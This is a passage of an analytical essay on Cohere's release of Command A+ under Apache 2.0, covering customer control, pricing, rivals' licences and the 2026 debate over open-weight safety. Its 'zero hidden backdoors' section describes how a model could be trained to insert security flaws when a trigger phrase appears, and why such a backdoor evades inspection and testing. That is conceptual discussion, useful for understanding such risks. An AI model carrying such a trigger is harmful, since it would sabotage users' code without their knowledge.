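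It also does not show that customers need an open licence in particular. Any company running a model on its own machines would have been safe from a similar cut-off, whether it had downloaded the weights for free or paid Cohere for them.

### What Apache 2.0 added for paying customers

Cohere was already selling this kind of protection. Gomez told Nolan that private deployments can run on systems with no internet connection, where Cohere cannot access them remotely or revoke the service. By Gomez's tests, a bank with a private deployment of Command A in 2025 therefore had most of the control that he and Frosst describe.

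| Gomez's test | Paid private deployment of an earlier Command model | Command A+ under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model and deciding when to update it | Possible in practice; the contract sets the limits | Any change allowed; no duty to update |
| Keeping outsiders away from data | Yes, on the customer's own isolated machines | The same |
| Moving the system and keeping it running without the supplier | Possible in practice; the right to do so depends on the contract | Allowed on any machine, with any supplier or none |

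The licence changes the customer's legal position but not data protection, which depends on where the model runs. Under a private agreement, the right to use the model commercially lasts as long as the agreement says, and the customer may have to renegotiate when it expires. Apache 2.0 has no expiry date. If Cohere raises its support fees, a bank can hire another firm and keep the same model. A new owner of Cohere could not change the terms on copies that customers already hold.

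The Apache 2.0 license also lets public bodies share the model, which a private contract might not allow. A national ministry that adapts Command A+ to its own forms and legal vocabulary can pass the result to every town hall in the country, or to an allied government, without asking Cohere's permission or counting users. This fits Gomez's view that countries should pool their efforts rather than each build everything alone.

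Organisations that never had a contract with Cohere gain far more from Apache 2.0 than existing customers do, because they get the right to commercial use free. The word "control" therefore describes their gain better than it describes that of the banks and ministries Cohere usually talks about.

Cohere also promised "no vendor lock-in", with no licensing restrictions or forced dependence on its other products. This is true of the model, but a customer that builds its daily work around North, Cohere's paid platform, may still find it hard to leave, because the licence on the weights doesn't make it easier to move agents and connections to a rival's software.

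The principle also doesn't easily explain the timing. If people can own AI only when developers open-source it, this was just as true when Cohere released its earlier Command models for non-commercial use. Frosst may have held his view throughout and persuaded his colleagues only in 2026, but something else must have changed for them to agree, perhaps the market for sovereign AI, the prospects for Cohere's paid products or the terms that rivals offered.

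### The claim of "zero hidden backdoors"

Cohere listed "zero hidden backdoors" among the features of Command A+ and explained this as full visibility into the model's architecture and behaviour. A backdoor is a concealed way to get into a system or change what it does. It could take two different forms in a language model, and open weights help much more with one than the other.

One worry is that the system might secretly send data to its maker or give its maker access. Weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves, so any such channel would have to be in the software that runs them. Customers can run Command A+ with open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and can disconnect the machine from outside networks. They still need to be careful with agents, because if a company lets the model send email or call web services, information can leave through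 those tools even without a backdoor.

The other worry is that someone might have trained the model to misbehave on a hidden signal. It might, for example, write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then insert a security flaw. The effect of this training would be spread over many of the model's 218 billion numbers, and researchers cannot yet determine a large model's full behaviour by examining its weights. Testing helps, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and are unlikely to find a deliberately obscure phrase. Cohere has not released the training data, which might contain traces of such tampering.

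There is no evidence that Command A+ contains a backdoor of either kind. Cohere can reasonably say that it did not insert one, but customers cannot inspect the weights to confirm that the model has none. Cohere itself could not easily rule out that someone had planted harmful examples in the web data it collected.

Open weights do allow some useful checks. Outside researchers can test the model as often as they like, without Cohere's permission and without Cohere seeing what they try. A customer can also confirm that its file is identical to the one others have tested and has not changed since. Users of a hosted model have to take the supplier's word for both. But researchers could already download and test earlier Command models under the non-commercial licence, so most of this transparency came from open weights rather than Apache 2.0.

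### The safety objection and the July 2026 letter

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot correct a mistake in the copies people already have. After the government's June order, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but it also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic could add it for every user because the model ran behind Anthropic's own safeguards. That central control had also exposed its customers to the order. Cohere could publish a safer version of Command A+, but it could not make anyone switch, and a person with bad intentions could keep the old copy or train the safeguards out of the new one.

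This objection applies to open weights under any licence. Nobody could recall the Command R weights after 2024 either, and the old use policy did little to stop criminals. With Apache 2.0, Cohere mainly gave up influence over companies that operate openly, such as a cloud firm that wants to sell access without safeguards.

Frosst's view of safety fits this approach. He told an audience of AI safety trainees that models should follow their preamble, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model before it starts work, "and that's it". Romanska reported that Frosst thinks a company might want to block hacking abilities that a national security agency needs to test its own defences. He also regards many scenarios of AI threatening human existence as unrealistic. His approach gives responsible organisations a great deal of freedom but offers no protection when the person writing the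 instructions intends harm.

Defenders of open release reply that withholding one more model achieves little when similar ones are already available. Anthropic's own tests give this argument some support, because Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, could produce the same exploit demonstration that had prompted the order against Fable 5. But the argument applies only to abilities that other open models already have, so it cannot justify the first open release of a model with a dangerous new ability.

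The argument became public in July 2026, when Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American systems. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged the US government not to restrict such models prematurely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter on X. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that it started with 25 signatories and had 235 by 2 August. OpenAI was among them, despite its earlier warnings.

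Cohere announced on 25 July that it had signed the letter. Frosst wrote that the people who use AI have to control it, since "otherwise it's just another piece of tech oligarchy control", and promised that Cohere would keep releasing open models. McLauchlan noted that Cohere was then the only signatory with headquarters in Canada. The letter was in one respect an odd one for Cohere to sign, because it presents open weights as a way to extend American leadership, while Cohere sells independence from American suppliers.

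The letter's case for customer control closely matches Cohere's case for Command A+. Its signatories argue that organisations want to avoid being locked into one provider and to keep the knowledge they build. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because attackers can breach them and because each company becomes a single point of failure if a few companies hold all the most capable systems.

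Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website, which Axios covered on 27 July in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control, but rejected its assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

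The two sides disagree less about a model like Command A+ than their public quarrel suggests. By Amodei's standard, the licence matters less than what the model can do, and he pointed approvingly to proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups, from testing. If Command A+ adds little to what an attacker can already do with other open models, his objection to its release is weak. They would find it harder to agree on a future Cohere model that was much better at biology or at finding software flaws, because Cohere could not take back the weights if it misjudged the risk.

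Each side also has money at stake. Axios observed that labs with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and The Next Web quoted critics who attributed Anthropic's refusal to its business strategy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Among the signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, cloud firms rent out machines for them, and Cohere had just released an open model.

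In an essay that Cohere published on 13 September, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving, a more worried position than Frosst's. But he objected to the dominant laboratories shaping the rules and accused them of acting as a "cartel". He compared their proposals to the American system for rating bonds, in which the regulator recognised three agencies in 1975 without publishing how others could qualify. Those agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a good reason to keep safety testing independent of the largest companies, but it doesn't address what Cohere should do if it finds a serious danger in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

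## The view that free weights will sell Cohere's paid products

Cohere also expects the free licence to make money. On 27 May 2026, a week after the release, Nick Frosst said at Toronto Tech Week that letting people use and build on Command A+ was "going to result in more business for us". According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth*, Frosst reasoned that Cohere can charge for what makes the technology useful, such as installation, connectors to other software, and search tools. Hemmadi added North, the company's agent platform, as another example.

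CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on AI*, a profile compiled from his public remarks, describes the Apache licence as a bet that Cohere's value lies in deployment, agent software and search rather than in the model alone. At the same event, Frosst said that a model's maker should not be able to shut the model off. He evidently sees no conflict between giving customers control and selling them more software.

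### How free weights could lead to sales

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A language model has many complements. A bank that uses a model to answer employees' questions about a client's mortgage also needs software that finds the right documents, checks whether the employee is allowed to see them, passes them to the model and keeps a record. If the model is free, the bank has more money to spend on that software, and some projects that were too expensive become affordable.

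Companies needed a contract with Cohere before they could use its earlier weights commercially. Under the new licence, a bank's engineers can run Command A+ on live loan files for months before contacting Cohere. Many users will never get in touch, but those who do will already know that the model works on their documents and what else they need.

Outside developers can help too. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reported that vLLM and Hugging Face's software supported Command A+ from the first day. They may also write guides, adapt the model to new chips or fine-tune it for a specialised field, at no cost to Cohere. Researchers and hobbyists could already do this with the earlier weights, so the new licence mainly brings in businesses. Fujitsu's technology chief, for example, said in Cohere's launch post that Fujitsu looked forward to using the model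 in its own AI products for customers.

Free use of the weights earns Cohere nothing unless some users go on to buy its products. Cohere has tried to link the free model to its paid products by building Command A+ for North. In Cohere's own tests inside North, the model answered questions from company files 20 per cent more accurately than Command A Reasoning and did 32 per cent better at analysing spreadsheets. The score for using information from earlier sessions rose from 39 to 54 per cent. Cohere used language models to grade the tests. Because the tests compare two Cohere models, they show that North's customers should upgrade, but not that users of the free weights need North.

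### What Cohere still charges for

Cohere opened the model but kept charging for most of the products around it. CostBench's *All Cohere API Plans & Pricing* (2026), a record of the company's prices in July, lists North and the search product Compass at custom prices. Two smaller families of models, Embed and Rerank, handle much of the search process. Embed turns text into numbers that software can compare by meaning, and Rerank orders the results by relevance.

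| Product | What the customer gets | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| North | A platform for building and running agents | None; by quote |
| Compass | Search across a company's own documents | None; by quote |
| Private deployment | Cohere's models on the customer's machines or in its isolated cloud account | None; by quote |
| Model Vault, with Embed or Rerank | Dedicated servers that Cohere runs | $4 to $10 per instance-hour |
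| Model Vault, with Command A+ | Dedicated servers that Cohere runs | $57.50 per instance-hour |

North has grown since the licence change. Riley (2026), in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*, described a major update on 5 October. Agents in North 2 can stop for a person's approval where a company requires it. The platform connects to Slack, GitHub and Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive, and Cohere plans connectors to financial data providers such as S&P Global and FactSet. Administrators can see how many tokens each employee and agent uses, cap spending, and screen prompts and answers for personal information. A bank could build all this itself around the free weights, but it would have to update each connector whenever the connected software changed.

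Anyone can also try Command A+ on Cohere's own servers. According to Cohere's documentation, the model is free there up to a rate limit, even for customers with production accounts, and production use goes through Model Vault. A more general Cohere page lists Command A+ among the models priced per token but gives no price. The first account is probably right, because CostBench found that Cohere gives per-token prices only for older models and asks customers to contact sales about the current ones.

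A small company that outgrows the free limit has to rent at least one instance from Cohere, even if it would use only a fraction of it. Another host that charges by the token could serve that company for less, and the licence allows this.

### An illustration of the cost

Published prices give a rough idea of what a company saves by running the model itself. Suppose it needs one copy of Command A+ available all the time, or 730 hours in an average month. Cohere says the 4-bit version needs at least two Nvidia H100 chips or one newer B200. The cloud provider VESSL AI (2026) listed an H100 at $2.39 an hour and a B200 at $5.50 in March. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026) found H100s for $1.38 to $1.87 in June on Vast.ai, a marketplace where individual owners rent out their machines. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* gives the rate for Model Vault.

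| Option | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Two H100s on Vast.ai | $2.76 to $3.74 | $2,015 to $2,730 |
| Two H100s from VESSL AI | $4.78 | $3,489 |
| One B200 from VESSL AI | $5.50 | $4,015 |
| One Command A+ instance in Model Vault | $57.50 | $41,975 |

On these figures, Model Vault costs about twelve times as much as two H100s from VESSL AI. But the comparison is inexact, because Cohere's price list does not state how many chips an instance contains. If an instance were a full server with eight H100s, renting those chips from VESSL AI would cost $13,958 a month, and Cohere's price would be only three times as high. With eight B200s, the rental would cost $32,120 a month, and most of the difference would disappear.

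Cohere may also have changed its price. Its newer documentation page, *Supported Models*, says Model Vault now charges by the hour for each chip rather than for each instance. Customers who commit for longer pay less, at least for the smaller models. A month of the cheapest Embed instance costs $2,500, compared with $2,920 at the hourly rate. Cohere gives the equivalent prices for Command A+ only on request.

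The rental figures also cover only the chips. The company still has to install, secure and monitor the model, and repair it at night. One copy needs at least two H100s. A single copy may be too slow for thousands of employees, and there is no spare if a machine fails. Renting a second pair would bring the VESSL AI bill to $6,979. Even so, renting one pair costs about $460,000 a year less than Model Vault, enough to pay for a small team of engineers.

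Scale makes self-hosting more attractive. A company that needs ten copies would pay Cohere ten times as much, but it would not need ten times as many engineers to run them itself. The largest customers therefore have the most to gain from leaving, provided they have the skills to self-host.

### When a customer would still pay

Cohere's best prospects are organisations that want a private system but do not want to run one. In its *Model Vault Overview*, Cohere promises dedicated servers, no storage of prompts or answers by default, and a choice of locations in the United States, Canada or the European Union. A hospital without specialists in AI hardware might reasonably prefer this service to hiring them.

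Since September, Cohere has also offered encrypted inference, which is hard for a company to build alone. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a model normally has to read its prompt unencrypted, and someone with privileged access to the machine could read it too. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a version of Model Vault that uses special processor features to keep the memory encrypted while the model works. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can see the data. With each answer, customers receive a report that lets them check which hardware and software handled it.

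Cohere charged nothing extra for this at launch. It probably hopes to win over companies that would otherwise have kept everything in-house, and Kerner noted that some large firms were already wary of suppliers. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. But encrypted vaults are so far available only in the United States, with Canada and the European Union to follow, so they don't yet suit a German ministry that wants to avoid American infrastructure.

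Regulated buyers such as banks also tend to want a contract that obliges the supplier to fix an agent if it stops working. On its *Model Vault* product page, Cohere promises "full operational responsibility" for deployment, maintenance, updates and scaling. That promise covers keeping the service running, but Cohere's liability for a wrong answer about a loan would depend on the contract.

A customer can buy some of these things without the others. Cohere's *Model Vault* documentation explains how to keep North, with its agents and data, on a company's own network and run only the model in a vault. Another company might run the free weights on its own chips and pay only for North. A software company that wants a model to sort its support tickets, and already has engineers who run such systems, may not need to buy anything from Cohere.

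### Mistral's similar business

Hemmadi pointed out that Mistral, the French developer, had already made a similar bet by opening its models and charging for customisation and for tools built on them. *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments*, a note from Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, adds that Mistral sells on-premises installation and help with implementation. Both companies court governments and large firms that want control over their AI, and can present open weights as proof that they offer it.

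Licences can differ between one developer's models, however, so "open-sourcing its models" is too simple a description of a whole range. Cohere hosts models from Mistral's Ministral, Devstral and Leanstral families in Model Vault, and it tells customers to check the developer's licence for each model before deploying it. Cohere's own licences also vary, and its older Command weights remain non-commercial.

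Mistral's example shows that another serious company finds the strategy plausible. It is weak evidence that the strategy works, since a developer can sell plenty of services to customers who would have bought them without the free weights. Cohere's free model also has to compete for attention with free models from Mistral, which has much the same sales pitch.

### Rival hosts and lost licence fees

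The most obvious risk is that other companies will sell Command A+ and keep the money. Microsoft already offers the model in its AI catalogue, where *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026* places it among models that customers buy directly from Microsoft, with "consistent support" and "no third-party dependencies". The page does not mention a payment to Cohere, and Apache 2.0 does not require one, though the two companies may have a private agreement. Under an earlier arrangement for Cohere's Embed and Rerank models, customers supplied their own computing power, and Microsoft described the usage fees as compensation for the developer.

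Microsoft's offer weakens the argument that customers will pay Cohere because they want an accountable supplier. A bank that wants a single contract and support line can get both from Microsoft, which it may well use already. Cohere can reply that it knows the model best, can customise it and can install it without involving an American cloud company. That should persuade a defence ministry, but it is less persuasive to an ordinary insurer that already keeps its records on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

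Smaller hosts also see a business opportunity in the free weights. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, advises readers in *Cohere API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* to evaluate Command A+ before they sign a quote for Cohere's private deployment. Spheron stands to gain from this advice, but a buyer could also use the free alternative to bargain with Cohere for a lower price.

Cohere also earns money from other developers' free models. Model Vault runs DeepSeek, Qwen, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral's models, and Cohere's *North 2* announcement invites customers to bring their own. This protects the platform business if Command A+ falls behind, but it complicates the commercial argument for giving Command A+ away. If any good free model creates demand for North, Cohere could let other developers pay for the training. Its own model has to add something, such as a better fit with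 North or a way to reach customers who would not consider a Chinese model.

Cohere also loses the fee for running the weights commercially. Sacra's *North Private Deployment for Regulated Enterprises* describes private deployments, Cohere's main source of revenue, as tied to software licensing. Two listings on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, suggest what customers paid. One prices Command A at $34.25 for each hour a machine runs it, or about $25,000 a month. The other prices Command R+ at $82.89 an hour and notes that Amazon's infrastructure charges may be extra.

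Replacing that income with hosting would be less profitable. Sacra attributes Cohere's high margins partly to customers running the models on their own hardware, which means Cohere does not pay for the computing. Cohere has to cover that expense when it hosts models in Model Vault. Installation also takes labour, and twice as many installations need roughly twice as many people. North is closest to the old business, because Cohere can write the software once and license it to many customers who run it themselves.

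Cohere will lose licence revenue gradually, because customers on long-term contracts must keep paying. Some customers were paying mainly for support and customisation and will renew. Outsiders cannot calculate how many new North customers Cohere needs to gain more than it loses, because the licence has no separate price. If rivals' free models were going to push licence fees down anyway, Cohere gave up less revenue than it would have earned at its old prices.

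### What the commercial view predicts

If Frosst is right, revenue from North, Model Vault and related services should grow faster than income from model licences shrinks. Cohere should also keep releasing capable models under permissive terms, since each release attracts new users and models lose their appeal as they age. If Cohere returned to a non-commercial licence for its next leading model, that would suggest the strategy had failed, or at least that Cohere had lost confidence in it.

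Kerner reported in September that Cohere also planned to open the software that serves models in Model Vault, so that independent auditors could confirm that it does not log or leak data. Although the plan has an obvious security purpose, Cohere would again be giving away a layer of its technology and charging to operate it.

Growth in total revenue would be a poor test of this view, because demand for AI from outside the United States rose after the government cut off Anthropic's models in June, and the merger with Aleph Alpha would bring in customers regardless of the licence. The share of new North and Model Vault customers who had first used the free weights would be better evidence, and Cohere's sales staff could collect it by asking them.

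## The view that rivals' permissive licences left Cohere little choice

By May 2026, companies could download several models comparable to Command A+, or stronger, and use them commercially for free. This suggests that Cohere had little choice but to change its licence. Few new customers would pay Cohere for commercial rights that DeepSeek and Alibaba gave away. The old terms also kept companies from trying Cohere's model on real work, which they could do with rivals' models as soon as they downloaded them.

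Cohere has not confirmed this view, which is an inference from the state of the market. Its leaders talked about customer control and new business, and commentators have mostly not said that rivals forced the change. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, a review of new open models, called the switch from a non-commercial licence "more than welcome" but cautioned that companies' exact motives are hard to know. The closest support comes from Hugging Face (2026), which reported in March that Western organisations were increasingly looking for commercially deployable alternatives to Chinese models. Under the old terms, they could use a Command model commercially only after negotiating with Cohere's sales team.

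Low prices added to the pressure. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on economic and security relations with China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products. Companies could download a Chinese model for free and run it themselves, or rent one cheaply.

### What rivals' licences allowed in May 2026

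Several of Cohere's rivals used the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows any use as long as copies keep its notice. Others used a "modified MIT" licence, which adds the developer's own conditions and can be much stricter than the original.

| Model | Released | Licence | Limits on commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release need permission; products must display "Built with Llama"; list of forbidden uses |
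| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | February 2026 | MIT | None |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | Nvidia's own | Allowed on Nvidia's conditions |
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | MiniMax's own | Written permission required; list of forbidden uses, including military ones |
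| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Under the original K2 terms, the largest products must display the model's name |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | 24 April 2026 | MIT | None |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | Modified MIT | Exceptions for companies with high revenue |
| Command A+ | 20 May 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |

VentureBeat contrasted Command A+ with models from "many leading AI companies" whose terms keep large enterprises from using them commercially or forbid training competing systems. Some rivals do have such terms. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 (2026) lets individuals, non-profits and academics use the model free of charge, but requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use. This is close to Cohere's old arrangement.

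But comparable models already had similarly permissive licences when Cohere released Command A+. DeepSeek (2026) had released V4 under the MIT licence 26 days earlier. The smaller version, V4 Flash, has 285 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It is the closest in size to Command A+ of the Chinese models in the table that have no limits on commercial use. SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5 as an MIT release, and The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5-397B came with the Apache licence Cohere later chose. A buyer who wanted a Western model could already get gpt-oss-120b or Mistral Large 3 on those terms.

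Cohere's terms stood out against those of Mistral, its most direct competitor. The Decoder reported that Mistral switched from Apache 2.0 to a licence with exceptions for high-revenue companies when it released Medium 3.5. An earlier Mistral licence of this kind withdrew all rights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. Almost every large bank would be over that limit. Cohere released its best model three weeks after Medium 3.5, without any such condition.

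The Chinese company Moonshot set a milder condition for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. The licence, which Willison (2026) quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, let everyone use the model commercially but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. NVIDIA (2026) lists K2.6, the version current in May 2026, under a modified MIT licence too.

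Nvidia simplified its terms soon after Cohere did. By late June it had dropped its custom licence and released Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for model weights. Brand and Lambert prefer OpenMDW even to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which they consider similar in spirit but poorly suited to weights because they were written for software.

### How the pressure grew from 2024

Cohere was in a much stronger position when it released its first Command weights. On 9 April 2024, Willison noted that Command R+ had reached sixth place on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between answers from two unnamed models. It was ahead of one version of GPT-4 and every other model with downloadable weights. Users in the Hugging Face discussion *License* were asking Cohere to put Command R under Apache 2.0 or MIT, and Cohere declined. It could do so because anyone who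 wanted the top-ranked downloadable model had to accept its terms or pay.

That advantage did not last. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on the same ranking in December 2024, after DeepSeek released V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, under the MIT licence. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traces much of the following year's progress in open models to that release. Baidu went from publishing nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 to publishing more than 100 models and other repositories there in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before. According to The Decoder, Stanford researchers concluded that Chinese open-weight models had become "unavoidable" in global competition.

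Use of the models also shifted. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models hosted by many companies. Among the ten open models that handled the most text there each month, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months, according to Lambert and Brand. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) does not use OpenRouter as a measure because the service's users and selection of models are limited. OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to use by banks and ministries that keep their models on private machines, which are the customers Cohere depends on.

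A restrictive licence can put developers off. When MiniMax released M2.7, a developer who liked the model wrote on Hugging Face that he might have to look elsewhere "just to be sure", because he could not tell whether earning even a cent from it would break the terms. Others worried that the ban extended to any code the model wrote, so a weekend fix to a free program could cause trouble once a business used it. Cohere's own non-commercial licence raised the same problem, because the company said the licence covered outputs. Lambert and Brand also credit the popularity of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 to its permissive licence and wide range of sizes.

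Even so, MiniMax recorded 908,553 downloads of M2.7 in one month. Restrictive terms evidently don't stop a strong model from spreading among hobbyists and researchers, who can use it lawfully. The figure doesn't show how many companies decided against using it, and companies are the users Cohere would have been losing.

### What the 41 per cent figure counts

In its report on the release of Command A+, BetaKit illustrated China's lead by stating that "41 percent of AI models downloaded last year were built in China". The number comes from Hugging Face's spring 2026 review of its own platform, but Hugging Face wrote that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the past year, not 41 per cent of the models downloaded. If a thousand people download one Qwen model, that adds a thousand downloads but only one model. The distinction matters because the 200 most popular models account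 for almost half of all downloads.

daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates the period from February 2025 to February 2026, rather than the calendar year, and gives the American share as 36.5 per cent. Other counts from the same platform give very different results.

| Count | What it includes | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Downloads on the platform | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
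| The Decoder | Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models less than a year old, at most one per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race and the price to pay*. The third row's percentages follow from Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion Chinese and 723 million American downloads, out of 2.04 billion.

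Longpre and colleagues report much lower shares for both countries, partly because they count individuals and international online groups separately, and these together account for more than half of the downloads. Many of these uploaders shrink or repackage other developers' models. One group that prepares models for home computers accounts for 16.4 per cent by itself. A Qwen model that it repackages seems to count as the group's rather than as China's, so the 17.1 per cent probably understates how many people were running models of Chinese origin.

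Downloads are also a poor measure of business use. Lambert and Brand explain that the standard count includes any request for a model's files, so software that fetches a small model for an automatic test adds to the total every night. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds only one download. About three quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than any in the Command A family.

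Chinese models were less prominent among those closer to Command A+ in size. Lambert and Brand ranked models with 100 to 250 billion parameters on 23 May 2026, three days after Cohere's release. The American company OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which already had an Apache licence, led with 37.8 million downloads. Four older Mistral models followed with between 4.8 and 6.1 million each, and the most popular Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, came sixth with 4.4 million. Chinese developers dominated the small models, and DeepSeek led among those too large for most companies to run. The 41 per cent figure therefore exaggerates how much of the pressure on Cohere came from China.

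### Why buyers might choose a weaker Western model

Command A+ could find customers without beating every Chinese model, because a gap in performance matters less to the buyers who will not consider Chinese models. VentureBeat judged that it trailed DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax in agentic coding and general ability, but BetaKit reported that Cohere was offering it as a secure alternative to open models from China.

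There is some evidence of this demand. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model in its size class at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 11 times as many after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the benchmark for its own, larger class throughout, even though the best Chinese open models outperformed the best American ones. But the two American models are also easier to run than DeepSeek's, so the comparison doesn't show how much nationality matters. Hugging Face also found that people tend to use models from their own region, often because those models handle their language better.

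Government procurement rules can exclude Chinese models before anyone compares them with the alternatives. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems in February 2025. Private companies that sell to governments may also avoid Chinese models so that they do not have to replace one during a contract.

Security worries are better founded for hosted services than for downloaded weights. If a company sends its files to a service in China, the operator receives them, and the Chinese authorities may be able to demand them. A hospital that runs Qwen on an isolated machine sends no data to Alibaba, just as it would send none to Cohere if it ran Command A+ there. Concern about leaking patient records is therefore a weak reason to prefer Cohere's weights, provided the hospital controls the software and connections around the model.

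A model run offline still has whatever its developer trained into it, such as a reluctance to discuss subjects censored in China or, in the worst case, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Buyers cannot rule out such a trigger in Command A+ either. A buyer who prefers Cohere on these grounds relies on its reputation and on the Canadian and European courts that could hold it to account.

Buyers got another reason for caution on 8 September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

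Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official told the agency that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The second account seems more plausible, since DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes several design changes that make it cheaper to run on long texts, and a developer cannot obtain those by copying answers.

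For a company choosing a model, the accusation creates more of a political risk than a technical one. A cautious legal department might fear that Washington will penalise the developers or their customers, and the MIT licence offers no protection against that. The accusation does not change how well DeepSeek's weights work or whether they send data anywhere. Cohere's terms for Command A+ let developers distil it. The accusation may help Cohere's sales, but it came 16 weeks after the release, so it cannot explain the choice of licence.

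A preference for Western models would not have made the old licence viable. A company that ruled out every Chinese model could still use gpt-oss-120b for free, and one that also wanted to avoid American suppliers could use Mistral Large 3. Cohere could charge such buyers for support or a better fit with their needs, but it was hard to charge them just for permission to use a model.

### Why competition does not explain the timing

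Cohere kept its restrictive terms for about 16 months after DeepSeek released R1. During that time it published Command A, Command A Vision and Command A Reasoning, all for non-commercial use only. The last came out 16 days after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Meanwhile, Cohere's revenue rose quickly, mostly from private deployments. If rivals' permissive licences had left Cohere no choice, its sales should have suffered or its licences should have changed well before May 2026.

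Hardware may account for part of the delay. When Cohere launched Command A in March 2025, it advertised that the model needed only two GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while competitors could need as many as 32. The launch post, which Willison quoted, named DeepSeek-V3 as a competitor. A bank with a small server room would have had to buy expensive machines to run a model that large, even if the weights were free. Command A's advantage shrank when OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre GPU. Cohere may have finished preparing Command A Reasoning by then and waited for its next major model to change course. This would explain the months after August 2025, but it is a guess, because Cohere has not described these decisions.

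Cohere could also have changed the licence on its older weights at any time, since it owned the rights, but it did not. It may have wanted to protect existing contracts for those models, or seen little to gain from opening weights it was about to replace. Either way, it did not treat the non-commercial licence as an urgent problem.

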